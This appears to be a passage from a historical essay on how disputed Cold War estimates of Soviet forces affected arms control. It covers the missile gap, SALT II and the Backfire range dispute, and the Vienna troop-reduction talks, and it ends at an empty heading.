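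A government planning its defences may sensibly consider the worst its rival could do. But a freeze set at the number of missiles Moscow could possibly have had would have allowed it hundreds that it didn't have.

Khrushchev tried to keep the estimates high. He said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" so long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff was useful to him as he tried to force the Western powers to accept new terms for Berlin. It also gave him a strong reason to keep inspectors out, because a single accurate survey would have exposed the bluff.

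Americans had their own reasons to repeat the high figures. The secret Gaither Report, produced in November 1957 by a committee Eisenhower had appointed to study civil defence, warned that US bombers might soon be vulnerable to a missile attack on their bases. It recommended raising the planned US force from 80 ICBMs to 600. The Washington Post published the gist the next month. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and told a television audience that October that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Dulles had already briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July, according to a letter described in Day's *Of myths and missiles*. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The CIA's figures were also still much too high, so Kennedy could cite official estimates that supported a weaker version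 of his claim.

The evidence improved quickly from August 1960, when CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, returned usable film of the Soviet Union. Its next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff. In June most US agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, while the Army and Navy estimated "a few" and the Air Force at least 120. By September satellite photographs covered enough territory to rule out most of the suspected ICBM sites, and the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

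### The search for missiles reaches the summit

In November and December 1958, during the missile gap years, experts from ten countries met in Geneva to discuss surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of how to watch missiles, aircraft and troops. The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss troop cuts in central Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. The two sides could not agree on what the conference was for, a dispute that a better count of ICBMs would not have settled, and it ended without a result.

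Negotiations on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva the same autumn and got much further. The parties did not need to count missiles, because they proposed to stop an activity and would both start from zero. But they seriously disagreed about how many underground explosions an inspector might mistake for earthquakes. In early 1959 American scientists concluded from new tests that the number was higher than experts from both sides had assumed, and Moscow suspected that this was a pretext for more inspections on its territory. Even so, by March 1960 the two sides were close to a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would halt temporarily. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt, and expected to discuss both at a summit in Paris in May.

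The missile gap had a more indirect effect on this negotiation. Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview for a CIA collection of documents, attribute the pause partly to Soviet protests and partly to hopes for an arms agreement. Those hopes therefore helped preserve the false estimate, because the flights might have corrected it. Pressure at home to find the missiles grew until Eisenhower allowed the flights to resume.

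On 1 May 1960, two weeks before the Paris summit, a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. His main targets included the missile test range at Tyuratam and the suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter write that the missile gap controversy led directly to this flight. They also think the photographs would have revealed launch facilities at Plesetsk and Yur'ya and a new type of missile, which would have undermined the assumptions behind the estimates. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but would not apologise, and the summit collapsed before it discussed a test ban.

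The U-2 incident is the best evidence that the missile gap damaged an agreement, though the two governments fell out over the flight rather than over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The United States sent the aircraft into Soviet airspace because it was unsure of that number. It's also hard to say how much the quarrel hurt the chances of an agreement. The negotiators had yet to agree on inspections, which remained the main obstacle in later rounds. Khrushchev had little prospect of getting what he wanted on Berlin at the Paris summit, so he may by then have had less reason to want it to succeed. When the Kennedy administration returned to the test ban talks in 1961 with some concessions, Moscow asked for a veto over the inspectorate and then resumed testing.

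### What the truth changed

In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was well ahead, but it did not reduce its missile plans. Kennedy had sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in his first months in office, and they kept growing. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled the final number of Minuteman missiles at 1,000 only in late 1964, three years after the gap had disappeared from the estimates. McNamara later described the large American force as insurance against a Soviet build-up that might have happened. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted many more missiles, so political pressure probably mattered too.

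The one important agreement in these years was the treaty of August 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments, and it left out the underground tests that had caused the argument about inspections. Either is a likelier cause of the agreement than the corrected missile estimates.

A more direct test came on 21 January 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear weapons carriers. By then both governments knew that the United States was ahead, with several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union and more missiles on submarines. The Soviet government declined because it objected to inspection without disarmament and did not want to make American superiority permanent.

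In the bargaining model, if two sides agree about the balance, there should be some deal that both would accept, but it may not be the one on offer. Moscow expected to do better by building. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, a 1974 article by the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, reports that the Soviet ICBM force grew from about 200 in 1964–65 to 570 by mid-1967. American officials did not expect this. McNamara said in April 1965 that there was no sign of the Soviets seeking a force as large as the American one. If he had foreseen the build-up, he might have thought it worth offering Moscow more to prevent it, such as a freeze that let it catch up part of the way. Nobody can show that Moscow would have accepted such an offer, or that Congress would have allowed it. But the build-up suggests that by 1964 the error to worry about was no longer overestimating what the Soviet Union would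 build, but underestimating it.

### Why the estimates ran high

The agencies' lack of information can't be the whole explanation. British analysts had very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence, but their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. The two groups filled the gaps in their knowledge with different assumptions. For most of the period, however, the British judged Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles rather poorly, and these were the ones that could reach Britain.

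US analysts made their most damaging assumption about the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6. Soviet engineers kept testing it, so the analysts assumed the army would deploy it widely. The SS-6 worked well as a space rocket but was a poor weapon, because its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed large installations to support it. Moscow decided to build only a few launchers and wait for the next generation of missiles. Analysts had made much the same mistake with the Bison bomber, which they assumed Moscow would mass-produce even though it was apparently never satisfied with the aircraft.

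Soviet secrecy also made a high estimate difficult to refute. In April 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have put ICBMs. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated none of the others better than "possible". CIA analysts had calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found it strange that nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that the missiles must be in areas the U-2 had not photographed. Bird and Bird describe refuting the high estimate as proving a negative. Until satellites had covered nearly all the likely sites, the Air Force could argue that the missiles were at the remaining ones.

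The agencies that made the estimates also had an interest in the result. In August 1960, Air Force intelligence expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA about 400, and the Army and Navy 200. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, most of which would go to the Air Force. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gained from a low figure. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say these supported the services' short-term interests.

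The Air Force may have believed its own estimate. The Arms Control Association considers its motives hard to establish, and Bird and Bird think the services argued from conviction. An officer who has spent his career preparing for a large Soviet attack may well expect one. A service's interest in an estimate also doesn't reliably show that the estimate is wrong. The Army and Navy had as much to gain from their number as the Air Force had from its own, yet theirs was the closest to the truth, although it was still more than twice the real figure of 91.

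The rules of the time made this worse, because the military services supplied the intelligence on foreign forces and the CIA had only a limited right to produce its own. The bomber and missile gaps helped the CIA win a larger role. A second opinion from an agency that doesn't buy weapons is a sensible protection against this kind of bias, although the CIA's own projections of Soviet ICBMs were also far too high.

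### Wohlstetter's reply

By the early 1970s many critics of US defence policy thought the two gaps were part of a pattern in which American planners regularly overestimated Soviet forces, built weapons to match the estimate, and so drove the arms race themselves. To test this claim, Wohlstetter collected 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress, beginning in 1962, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the predicted dates.

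The Soviet force turned out larger than the middle of the predicted range in 49 of the 51 cases, and larger than the top in 42. The middle of the range averaged only 67% of the eventual number for ICBMs and 74% for submarine-launched missiles. The error was greater for weapons that the Soviet Union had not yet begun to install. On average it added three times as many new ICBMs as the middle prediction. Wohlstetter also argued that the missile gap was only part of the error, because in the same years US agencies underestimated the shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much as they overestimated the ICBMs.

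The evidence is good, but weaker than the count of 51 suggests. Secretaries repeated similar predictions year after year, so one misjudged Soviet build-up could produce many wrong predictions. The series also starts in 1962, just after the missile gap had embarrassed those who had guessed high. Wohlstetter himself suggests that this embarrassment encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme, and he claims only that officials err in both directions and are sometimes right.

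*Foreign Policy* printed several answers beside Albert Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms control specialists, complained that he was arguing against a view few analysts held, that the United States always overestimated. In their view, American officials were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could develop a new weapon, then too quick to assume that it would mass-produce it, and finally surprised at how long production went on. Halperin and Stone also objected to counting only missiles. In the same period, officials expected Soviet missiles to become accurate and to carry several independently aimed warheads sooner than they did, so the United States may not have underestimated the threat as a whole. Classified estimates also did not determine what the public believed, because officials could make a small threat look large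 by choosing which secrets to release.

Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, added that the United States had greatly overestimated Soviet missile defences in the early 1960s. He recalled a forecast of some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones, but the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The United States had meanwhile put multiple warheads on its missiles, partly to get through the defences it expected.

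The columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", defended his alarm even though the gap had proved imaginary. He estimated that about 30% of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, and he compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette. He was wrong to treat the share of analysts who held a view as the probability that they were right. But his argument explains why some people reject a best estimate. If being wrong could mean national destruction, they will prepare for the top of the range, and a new estimate will reassure them only if it rules out the worst case.

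Critics of the CIA drew on Wohlstetter's findings, and in 1976 they secured a review of its estimates by outsiders, known as Team B. His point that errors in estimates have no fixed effect on policy may be more useful for arms limitation. McNamara gave the growth of the Soviet missile force as a reason not to build a large defence against it, since Moscow could add more missiles. A high estimate can therefore persuade a government that a competition isn't worth the money, which ought to make a limit more attractive.

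### Grading the evidence

The evidence that the bomber gap blocked an agreement is very weak. The failure of the London talks can be explained without knowing how many Bison bombers existed. The Soviet government knew the true number when it rejected Open Skies, and its refusal is easier to explain as an attempt to hide a small force than as the result of a mistaken belief that the force was large.

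The case that the missile gap directly prevented an agreement is also weak, mainly because Eisenhower, who decided what the United States would offer, doubted the alarming figures. Senators who took them seriously might have tried to defeat a treaty that he brought home from Paris, but no treaty reached the Senate. The case that the missile gap prevented an agreement indirectly, by leading to the U-2 flight, is moderate. The documents support the link from the disputed estimate to the flight, and there is little doubt that the flight wrecked the summit. Whether the summit would otherwise have led to a test ban is a guess.

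The freeze offer of 1964 counts against the idea that disputed estimates prevent agreements, because both sides had a correct view of the balance and still did not reach a deal. It is only one case, and a harsh test, since the Soviet Union was behind but had the factories to catch up. Neither government had made a comparable offer between 1957 and 1961, when Washington feared that it was about to fall behind and would have had the most to gain from a freeze. In a negotiation then, Khrushchev would have had to either admit that he had four launchers or ask for a limit based on missiles he could not show to an inspector.

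## What did the "window of vulnerability" do to SALT II?

By the early 1970s satellites had largely ended the argument about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled the main terms of a longer treaty. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including at most 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, signed that treaty, SALT II, with Brezhnev in Vienna in June 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it. The quality of the Soviet missiles, above all their accuracy, alarmed the treaty's critics.

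### What the critics feared

The new missiles of the 1970s carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. This reduced the number of missiles needed for a surprise attack. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker who sends two warheads at each silo uses two missiles to destroy at most one, but a single missile with ten warheads can attack five silos.

According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), participants in the American debate of the late 1970s often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of US land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. Those numbers fit an attack with the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. With ten warheads each, 210 SS-18s would carry 2,100, or two for nearly every one of the 1,054 American silos. The attack would leave the United States with about 100 land-based missiles and the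 Soviet Union with almost 1,200.

American submarines at sea and bombers in the air would survive such an attack. But submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy silos, and bombers would take hours to arrive. The critics therefore thought a president could retaliate only against Soviet cities, and might not dare to, because the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return with its remaining missiles. If Soviet leaders understood this, they could take more risks in a crisis without firing anything. The danger would begin in the early 1980s, when accurate Soviet missiles entered service, and this "window of vulnerability" would last until new American missiles arrived in the mid-to-late 1980s.

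The accuracy estimate supports only the first step of this argument. The later steps depend on what frightened leaders would do, and better intelligence about missiles could not settle that.

### Two leaders on two measures

Much of the argument was about throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads, any decoys and the device that releases them that a missile can send towards its targets. The Soviet SS-18 had seven or eight times the throw-weight of the Minuteman III, the most modern American land-based missile. Critics of the treaty saw the difference as spare capacity that the Soviet Union could later use to carry more warheads.

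The two sides had built different forces for practical reasons. Former Soviet officials told American interviewers that large land-based missiles were cheaper to make and that Soviet geography made submarines hard to deploy (Burr and Savranskaya, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009). The United States put more of its warheads on submarines and bombers. It also stopped adding launchers in 1967 and put more warheads on each missile instead. The Soviet Union overtook it in land-based launchers in 1969 and in all missile launchers and bombers in 1973. But in 1980 the United States still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA collection.

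The American critics stressed a measure on which their own side did badly, contrary to the tendency that Müller and Albert describe, probably because they were addressing a domestic audience and wanted larger US forces. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the 1972 agreements, argued in 1976 for comparing "residual potential", the throw-weight each side would have left after a first attack. The intelligence agencies adopted similar measures around that time. In 1978 they projected that by 1988 a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would leave at most about 17 of 1,000 Minutemen, while about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos would survive an American attack of the same kind.

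Both numbers in this comparison depended on the quality of Soviet equipment. US estimates put the strength of Soviet silos at 5,000 pounds per square inch, and sometimes at 15,000 or more. Soviet records that Podvig used show that no silo could withstand more than 1,500, and that in 1979 about 40% could withstand no more than 150. He calculates that about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have been available to retaliate that year, less than half of the 650 that were expected to survive in the 1978 estimate.

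### From 470 metres to 220

In 1974 the Soviet Union deployed its first missiles with independently aimed warheads. US agencies agreed at the time that the missiles had a circular error probable (CEP) of about 470 metres at best, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target. They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might have a CEP of 280 metres. By these estimates, the Soviet Union would not seriously threaten American silos until the middle or late 1980s.

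Critics of the agencies thought this was complacent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked in August 1975 for a rival assessment. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The result was Team B, whose three groups examined the same secret evidence as the official estimators. One group studied Soviet missile accuracy and another studied air defences. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives.

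The accuracy group challenged the CEP estimate of 470 metres. The US agencies resisted at first, but after 1976 they generally used about 400. A year or two later they made a much larger revision, to 220–280 metres. The Soviet Union had begun testing improved versions of its missiles in October 1977, and the agencies apparently took them for the generation they had expected to appear in the 1980s. Garthoff attributes this revision to better-than-expected test results and says that Team B's arguments had little to do with it.

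Podvig compared these figures with papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet leadership. The papers give a CEP of 350–430 metres for the improved missiles. For the first generation they give 650–700 metres, so even the original American estimate overstated Soviet accuracy, and the revision after Team B increased the error. Accuracy in an actual attack may have been slightly worse, because the Soviet test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and missiles aimed at American silos would have flown 8,000 to 9,000. Most of Podvig's evidence comes from one official's papers, but they include the miss distances of individual test warheads, which Soviet planners had no obvious reason to falsify for their own use.

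### Why 200 metres mattered so much

A standard approximation gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo as

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(LR/CEP)^2}$$

where $LR$ is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. If the CEP equals the lethal radius, $P$ is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. Suppose the lethal radius is 300 metres and every warhead works. With a CEP of 400 metres, one warhead has a 32% chance of destroying the silo. Two warheads both fail with a probability of 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.46, so together they have a 54% chance. With a CEP of 220 metres, one warhead has a 72% chance and two have 92%.

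The table applies the same assumptions to the historical figures. A real calculation would use a different lethal radius for each type of warhead and silo.

| CEP in metres | Where the figure comes from | Chance that two warheads destroy a silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | US estimate for the first generation, 1974 | 43% | 570 |
| 400 | US estimate for the first generation, after 1976 | 54% | 460 |
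| 650–700 | Soviet records for the first generation | 22–26% | 740–780 |
| 220–280 | US estimate for the improved missiles | 80–92% | 80–200 |
| 350–430 | Soviet records for the improved missiles | 49–64% | 360–510 |

The result is so sensitive to CEP because the ratio of lethal radius to CEP is squared. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so halving the CEP helps an attacker as much as making each warhead eight times as powerful. Analysts could count silos in satellite images, but they had to infer the CEP from tests. An error of 150 or 200 metres was enough to change the predicted result from a damaging attack to the destruction of nearly all the silos.

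If one warhead in five fails, the chance of destroying a silo with two warheads at a CEP of 220 metres falls from 92% to 82%. The attacker would also have to time more than 2,000 explosions so that the first warhead at each silo did not destroy or deflect the second, which nobody had tried.

In 1981 the agencies judged that a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75–80% of the Minuteman silos, and could destroy about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates from the Soviet figures for accuracy, explosive power and numbers that the Soviet force barely reached the 75–80% level in 1991. The Soviet missiles that did achieve an accuracy of 220 metres entered service in 1988, and Moscow decided to develop them only in 1983.

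### The case for alarm

Those who sounded the alarm mostly used official figures. By 1978 the intelligence agencies' own projections supported the 90% figure, so no one had to invent it or take it from Team B. The agencies had also erred on the low side. Wohlstetter showed that they had badly underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, and Garthoff says they tended to underestimate its accuracy in the early 1970s. A senator who had seen the Soviet force outgrow the forecasts had some reason to expect it to do so again.

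Soviet intentions were not simply defensive. The officials whose interviews Burr and Savranskaya published said that Moscow had sought superiority in the number of land-based missiles. They also said that Soviet planners kept the option of striking first if they saw an American attack coming, until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. A new American missile takes about a decade to develop, so a government that waited until the threat was certain would have no response ready when it arrived. The Soviet Union did build missiles as accurate as the ones the Americans feared, about ten years later than the 1978 estimate implied.

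Team B's group on Soviet objectives went further, concluding that Moscow might expect to have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also accused the agencies of judging Soviet leaders as if they thought like Americans, a criticism that the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a draft memo of February 1977, calls the charge of constant underestimation too simple but accepts that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives.

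The group's account of those motives has not held up well. According to the former Soviet officials, the Defence Ministry concluded in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and nearly all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They had reasons to present themselves as peaceful after the Cold War, but the Soviet programme fits their account. It put less effort into accuracy than into protecting missiles and electronics so that the missiles could be fired after an attack. In the late 1970s Soviet engineers were developing a guided warhead that would have made the missiles much more accurate, but the government never deployed it on the missiles of that period.

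The choice of members probably explains some of Team B's conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the technical groups had contributed constructively. The committee thought that the choice of members for the objectives group had decided the outcome in advance, because they represented only one segment of opinion, and that the agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous outsiders. It did not try to judge who was right about the Soviet Union.

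### How far could the Backfire fly?

A second dispute about quality affected the treaty more directly, because it determined which weapons the treaty would count. The Tu-22M, which NATO called Backfire, was a new Soviet bomber that could attack ships and targets around the edges of Europe and Asia. If it could also reach the United States, it was arguably a heavy bomber, and each one would count toward the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400. Moscow insisted that it was a medium bomber and outside the limits.

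American agencies disagreed about the Backfire bomber with each other as well as with Moscow. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes how analysts measured the aircraft in satellite photographs, estimated how much fuel it could hold, and made assumptions about its engines and how its crews would fly it. In 1976 the CIA and the State Department put its range at 3,525–4,150 nautical miles, while the Air Force put it at 5,400. A naval intelligence officer observed that the answers depended largely on each side's starting assumptions. The true range, learned after the Cold War, was about 3,700 nautical miles.

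The Air Force had some good arguments. Early Backfires carried mid-air refuelling probes, and a crew on a one-way mission could reach much further. But the Soviet Union had few suitable tankers and was not building more, and it based the bombers where they could attack Europe and American ships. Bill Sweetman, a British aviation journalist, estimated the fuel load from a grainy magazine photograph and came within 8% of the real figure. McDonnell Douglas had studied the aircraft for the CIA. In a second-hand account given long afterwards, Sweetman recalled one of its engineers saying that the head of Air Force intelligence had threatened one of the company's fighter contracts unless it changed its numbers.

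The low estimate also drew suspicion. *Reckless Concessions*, a press editorial from Bush's time at the CIA, called the agency's new figure "politically convenient" because it would help the administration leave Backfire out of a treaty. During the bomber gap, people had suspected the Air Force of raising its estimate to get more aircraft. Once a treaty was under negotiation, a lower estimate could also look politically motivated.

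Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfires by 1984, which would have taken up more than a fifth of the Soviet ceiling. It actually had 235, or about a tenth of the ceiling. Even counting 235 would have forced Moscow to give up many missiles or other bombers, so its refusal to count them didn't depend on any misunderstanding about their range.

Croker (2012) traces the dispute from the Vladivostok accord to the Vienna summit of 1979. The dispute certainly delayed the treaty, but it was not the only cause. The two sides also disagreed about American cruise missiles, and in 1976 the Ford administration considered signing an agreement on everything else and leaving both weapons for later. Ford's rivals in that year's election were attacking his policy towards Moscow. In March 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts than those agreed at Vladivostok, and the Soviet government rejected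 them.

The negotiators reached an agreement without settling how far Backfire could fly. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union did not intend to make it intercontinental, according to MiGFlug's *The Bomber That Won by Being Good Enough*. Moscow also promised not to equip it for refuelling in the air and to build no more than 30 a year. The United States could check both promises fairly well from photographs. American analysts later estimated production in the year to July 1983 at 30.5 aircraft, close enough to the limit to suggest that Moscow kept its word.

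### The Senate in 1979

The treaty's opponents needed 34 votes to be sure of stopping it. The best-organised opposition came from the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and academics founded in 1976. Nitze, its leading spokesman on nuclear weapons, had advised Pipes's group in Team B. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of the SS-18 class, while the United States had none and could not build any. Nitze and his allies argued that this confirmed the Soviet lead in throw-weight just as improvements in missile accuracy were making that lead dangerous.

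The treaty's defenders included Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who called it modest but useful. They did not dispute their own intelligence agencies' judgment that Minuteman was becoming vulnerable, but argued that the treaty would keep the threat smaller. It allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, and at most ten warheads on an SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, which could have carried many more. If the Soviet Union put ten warheads on each of its 308 SS-18s and six on each of the other 512 missiles, it would have about 6,150 warheads on these launchers. US agencies predicted in 1981–82 that without the treaty it would have about 10,000 land-based warheads by 1988.

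The limit also mattered for Carter's planned remedy, which was to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. At two warheads per shelter, this would take 9,200 warheads, more than the treaty allowed the Soviet Union on its multiple-warhead launchers but fewer than it might have had without a treaty. The alarming estimate of Soviet accuracy was therefore also a reason to ratify. Critics fairly answered that the 308 largest Soviet missiles alone could carry 3,080 warheads, more than enough to attack every existing American silo. They didn't want the Senate to act as though the treaty had closed the window of vulnerability, because it hadn't.

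The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November by nine votes to six. In December the Armed Services Committee, which had no formal authority over treaties, voted ten to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt a report saying that SALT II as it stood was not in the interest of national security. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan a few days later, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, which never resumed.

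The invasion explains why the Senate did not vote, but the treaty was already in trouble. In late summer the administration had announced that a Soviet brigade was in Cuba. The brigade turned out to have been there for years, and the quarrel delayed the debate by weeks. In November, Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The United States had also lost listening posts in the Iranian revolution that it used to monitor Soviet missile tests, which worried senators who doubted that it could detect cheating. A few liberal senators disliked the treaty because it limited so little.

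The true accuracy figures would have deprived the critics of their most frightening number and perhaps won over some undecided senators. They would not have addressed other objections, which were to the 308 large missiles, the difficulty of verification or any bargain with Moscow. The estimate probably made the treaty harder to ratify and increased the new weapons Carter had to promise in return for votes. The evidence that it would have defeated the treaty without the invasion is much weaker, because nobody knows how the undecided senators would have voted.

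### After the alarm

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, Ford's former national security adviser, to decide where to base the MX missile. The commission considered American forces as a whole. Soviet submarines could hit bomber bases within minutes, but missiles fired at the silos from Soviet territory would take half an hour. If the Soviets launched both at once, the United States would have time to fire its land-based missiles after the bomber bases were hit. If they delayed the submarine attack so that everything landed together, the bombers would have time to take off. The commission concluded that a disarming attack was practically impossible, and recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, which had been said to be about to become indefensible.

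It reached this conclusion using the old, alarming estimates of accuracy. So the window largely closed because a respected group judged the same figures differently. The figures were corrected only afterwards. A 1973 National Intelligence Estimate had already made the same judgement, predicting a serious threat to Minuteman by 1982 but saying that the American deterrent as a whole would be safe. The December 1980 estimate said that the surviving American forces could destroy more than 70% of the value of the Soviet economy.

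The intelligence agencies could not easily press this point, because the Defense Department considered comparisons of US and Soviet forces its own responsibility. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence under Carter, included such comparisons in the 1979 and 1980 estimates. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services objected so strongly that the 1980 estimate contained two complete sets of main conclusions. It gave agreed numbers for Soviet missiles but no agreed judgment on whether the United States was in danger.

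The agencies also changed their forecast of when Minuteman would face a high threat, from 1981–85 in their 1974 estimate to 1980–81 in 1978. In early 1984 they began to lower their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, and in the estimate for 1984–85 they moved the date back to the early 1990s. The later date did not revive SALT II, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate had never been the real objection, because the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway.

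Both governments largely observed SALT II's limits although the treaty was never ratified. Reagan had called it fatally flawed, but his administration promised not to undercut it as long as Moscow did the same, and the United States later dismantled an older missile submarine to stay within it. Podvig's figures add up to 818 Soviet land-based launchers of the multiple-warhead types in 1984–86, two below the treaty's limit of 820. However, Moscow never reduced its overall total to the level ratification would have required, and Washington accused it of breaking several other provisions.

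The treaty may not have restrained the Soviet programme much. Soviet plans from around 1970 already called for 6,200–6,500 land-based warheads by the early 1980s, close to what SALT II would allow, and Podvig thinks that costs and the defence industry's internal bargaining limited the build-up. But if so, the United States could have made that ceiling legally binding without asking Moscow to give up much that it wanted.

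The United States was the first to exceed SALT II's limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. In November 1986, Time reported, it put into service its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles, which took its total one over the limit. By then U.S. intelligence agencies no longer expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force in the 1980s.

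## What happened when the two alliances could not agree on the count?

Starting in October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union, spent fifteen years and more than 450 sessions in Vienna discussing troop cuts in central Europe, but never agreed on a cut. For most of that time they disagreed about how many troops the Pact had there, even though soldiers should be easier to count than a missile's accuracy is to measure. Western governments called the negotiation Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions. The Pact kept the word "balanced" out of the official title because it implied that the Pact would have to cut more than NATO.

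Neither alliance had come to Vienna mainly to reduce its forces. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader in the US Senate, wanted to bring many American soldiers home from Europe. The talks let the Nixon administration answer that it would be foolish to withdraw troops for nothing when it might get Soviet withdrawals in return. Moscow wanted a European security conference that would confirm the borders drawn after 1945, and *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes the troop talks as the concession Moscow made to get it. Both sides therefore got much of what they wanted once the talks began, whether or not a treaty followed.

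### Equal cuts or equal forces

The negotiators agreed on the area: West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. In November 1973 the Western delegations estimated that the Pact had 925,000 ground troops there, including 460,000 Soviet troops, and that NATO had 777,000, including 193,000 Americans. They proposed an equal ceiling of about 700,000, which on these figures would have required the Pact to cut 225,000 soldiers and NATO 77,000.

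The Pact gave no figures of its own. It said the two sides were already about equal, and proposed that each cut its forces by the same percentage, about 17% over three years. If NATO's estimates were right, these cuts would have left the Pact with about 768,000 troops and NATO with 645,000, so the Pact would have kept most of its lead.

For the first few years the two sides disagreed about the rule as well as the count. In June 1978 the Pact accepted the equal ceiling of 700,000, on condition that NATO accept the Pact's figures for its own forces. From then on, the size of the Eastern cut depended almost entirely on whose count the negotiators used.

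### A gap of 157,000 soldiers

The Pact had released its first figures in June 1976, declaring 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel in the area at the start of that year. NATO put the Pact's numbers at 962,000 and 200,000, according to Bowman (1985) in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*. The two sides differed much less about NATO's ground forces, which numbered roughly 791,000.

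| | On the Pact's figures | On NATO's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pact ground troops, January 1976 | 805,000 | 962,000 |
| Pact cut needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | 262,000 |
| NATO cut needed to reach 700,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 |
| Pact soldiers cut for each NATO soldier | 1.2 | 2.9 |

An equal ceiling does not depend on a baseline, but the two sides would have kept counting differently after they signed. If the Pact had sent 105,000 soldiers home, it would have reached the ceiling by its own count, but by NATO's count it would still have had 857,000 and would have been breaking the treaty from the first day. If it had cut 262,000 to satisfy NATO, it would have had 543,000 by its own count, against NATO's 700,000.

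NATO therefore insisted on agreed figures before any cut. The Pact called the discrepancy a bogus issue that NATO was using to delay serious negotiation. It argued that if the forces were equal, both sides could start from about the same level without an agreed baseline.

### Who counts as a soldier?

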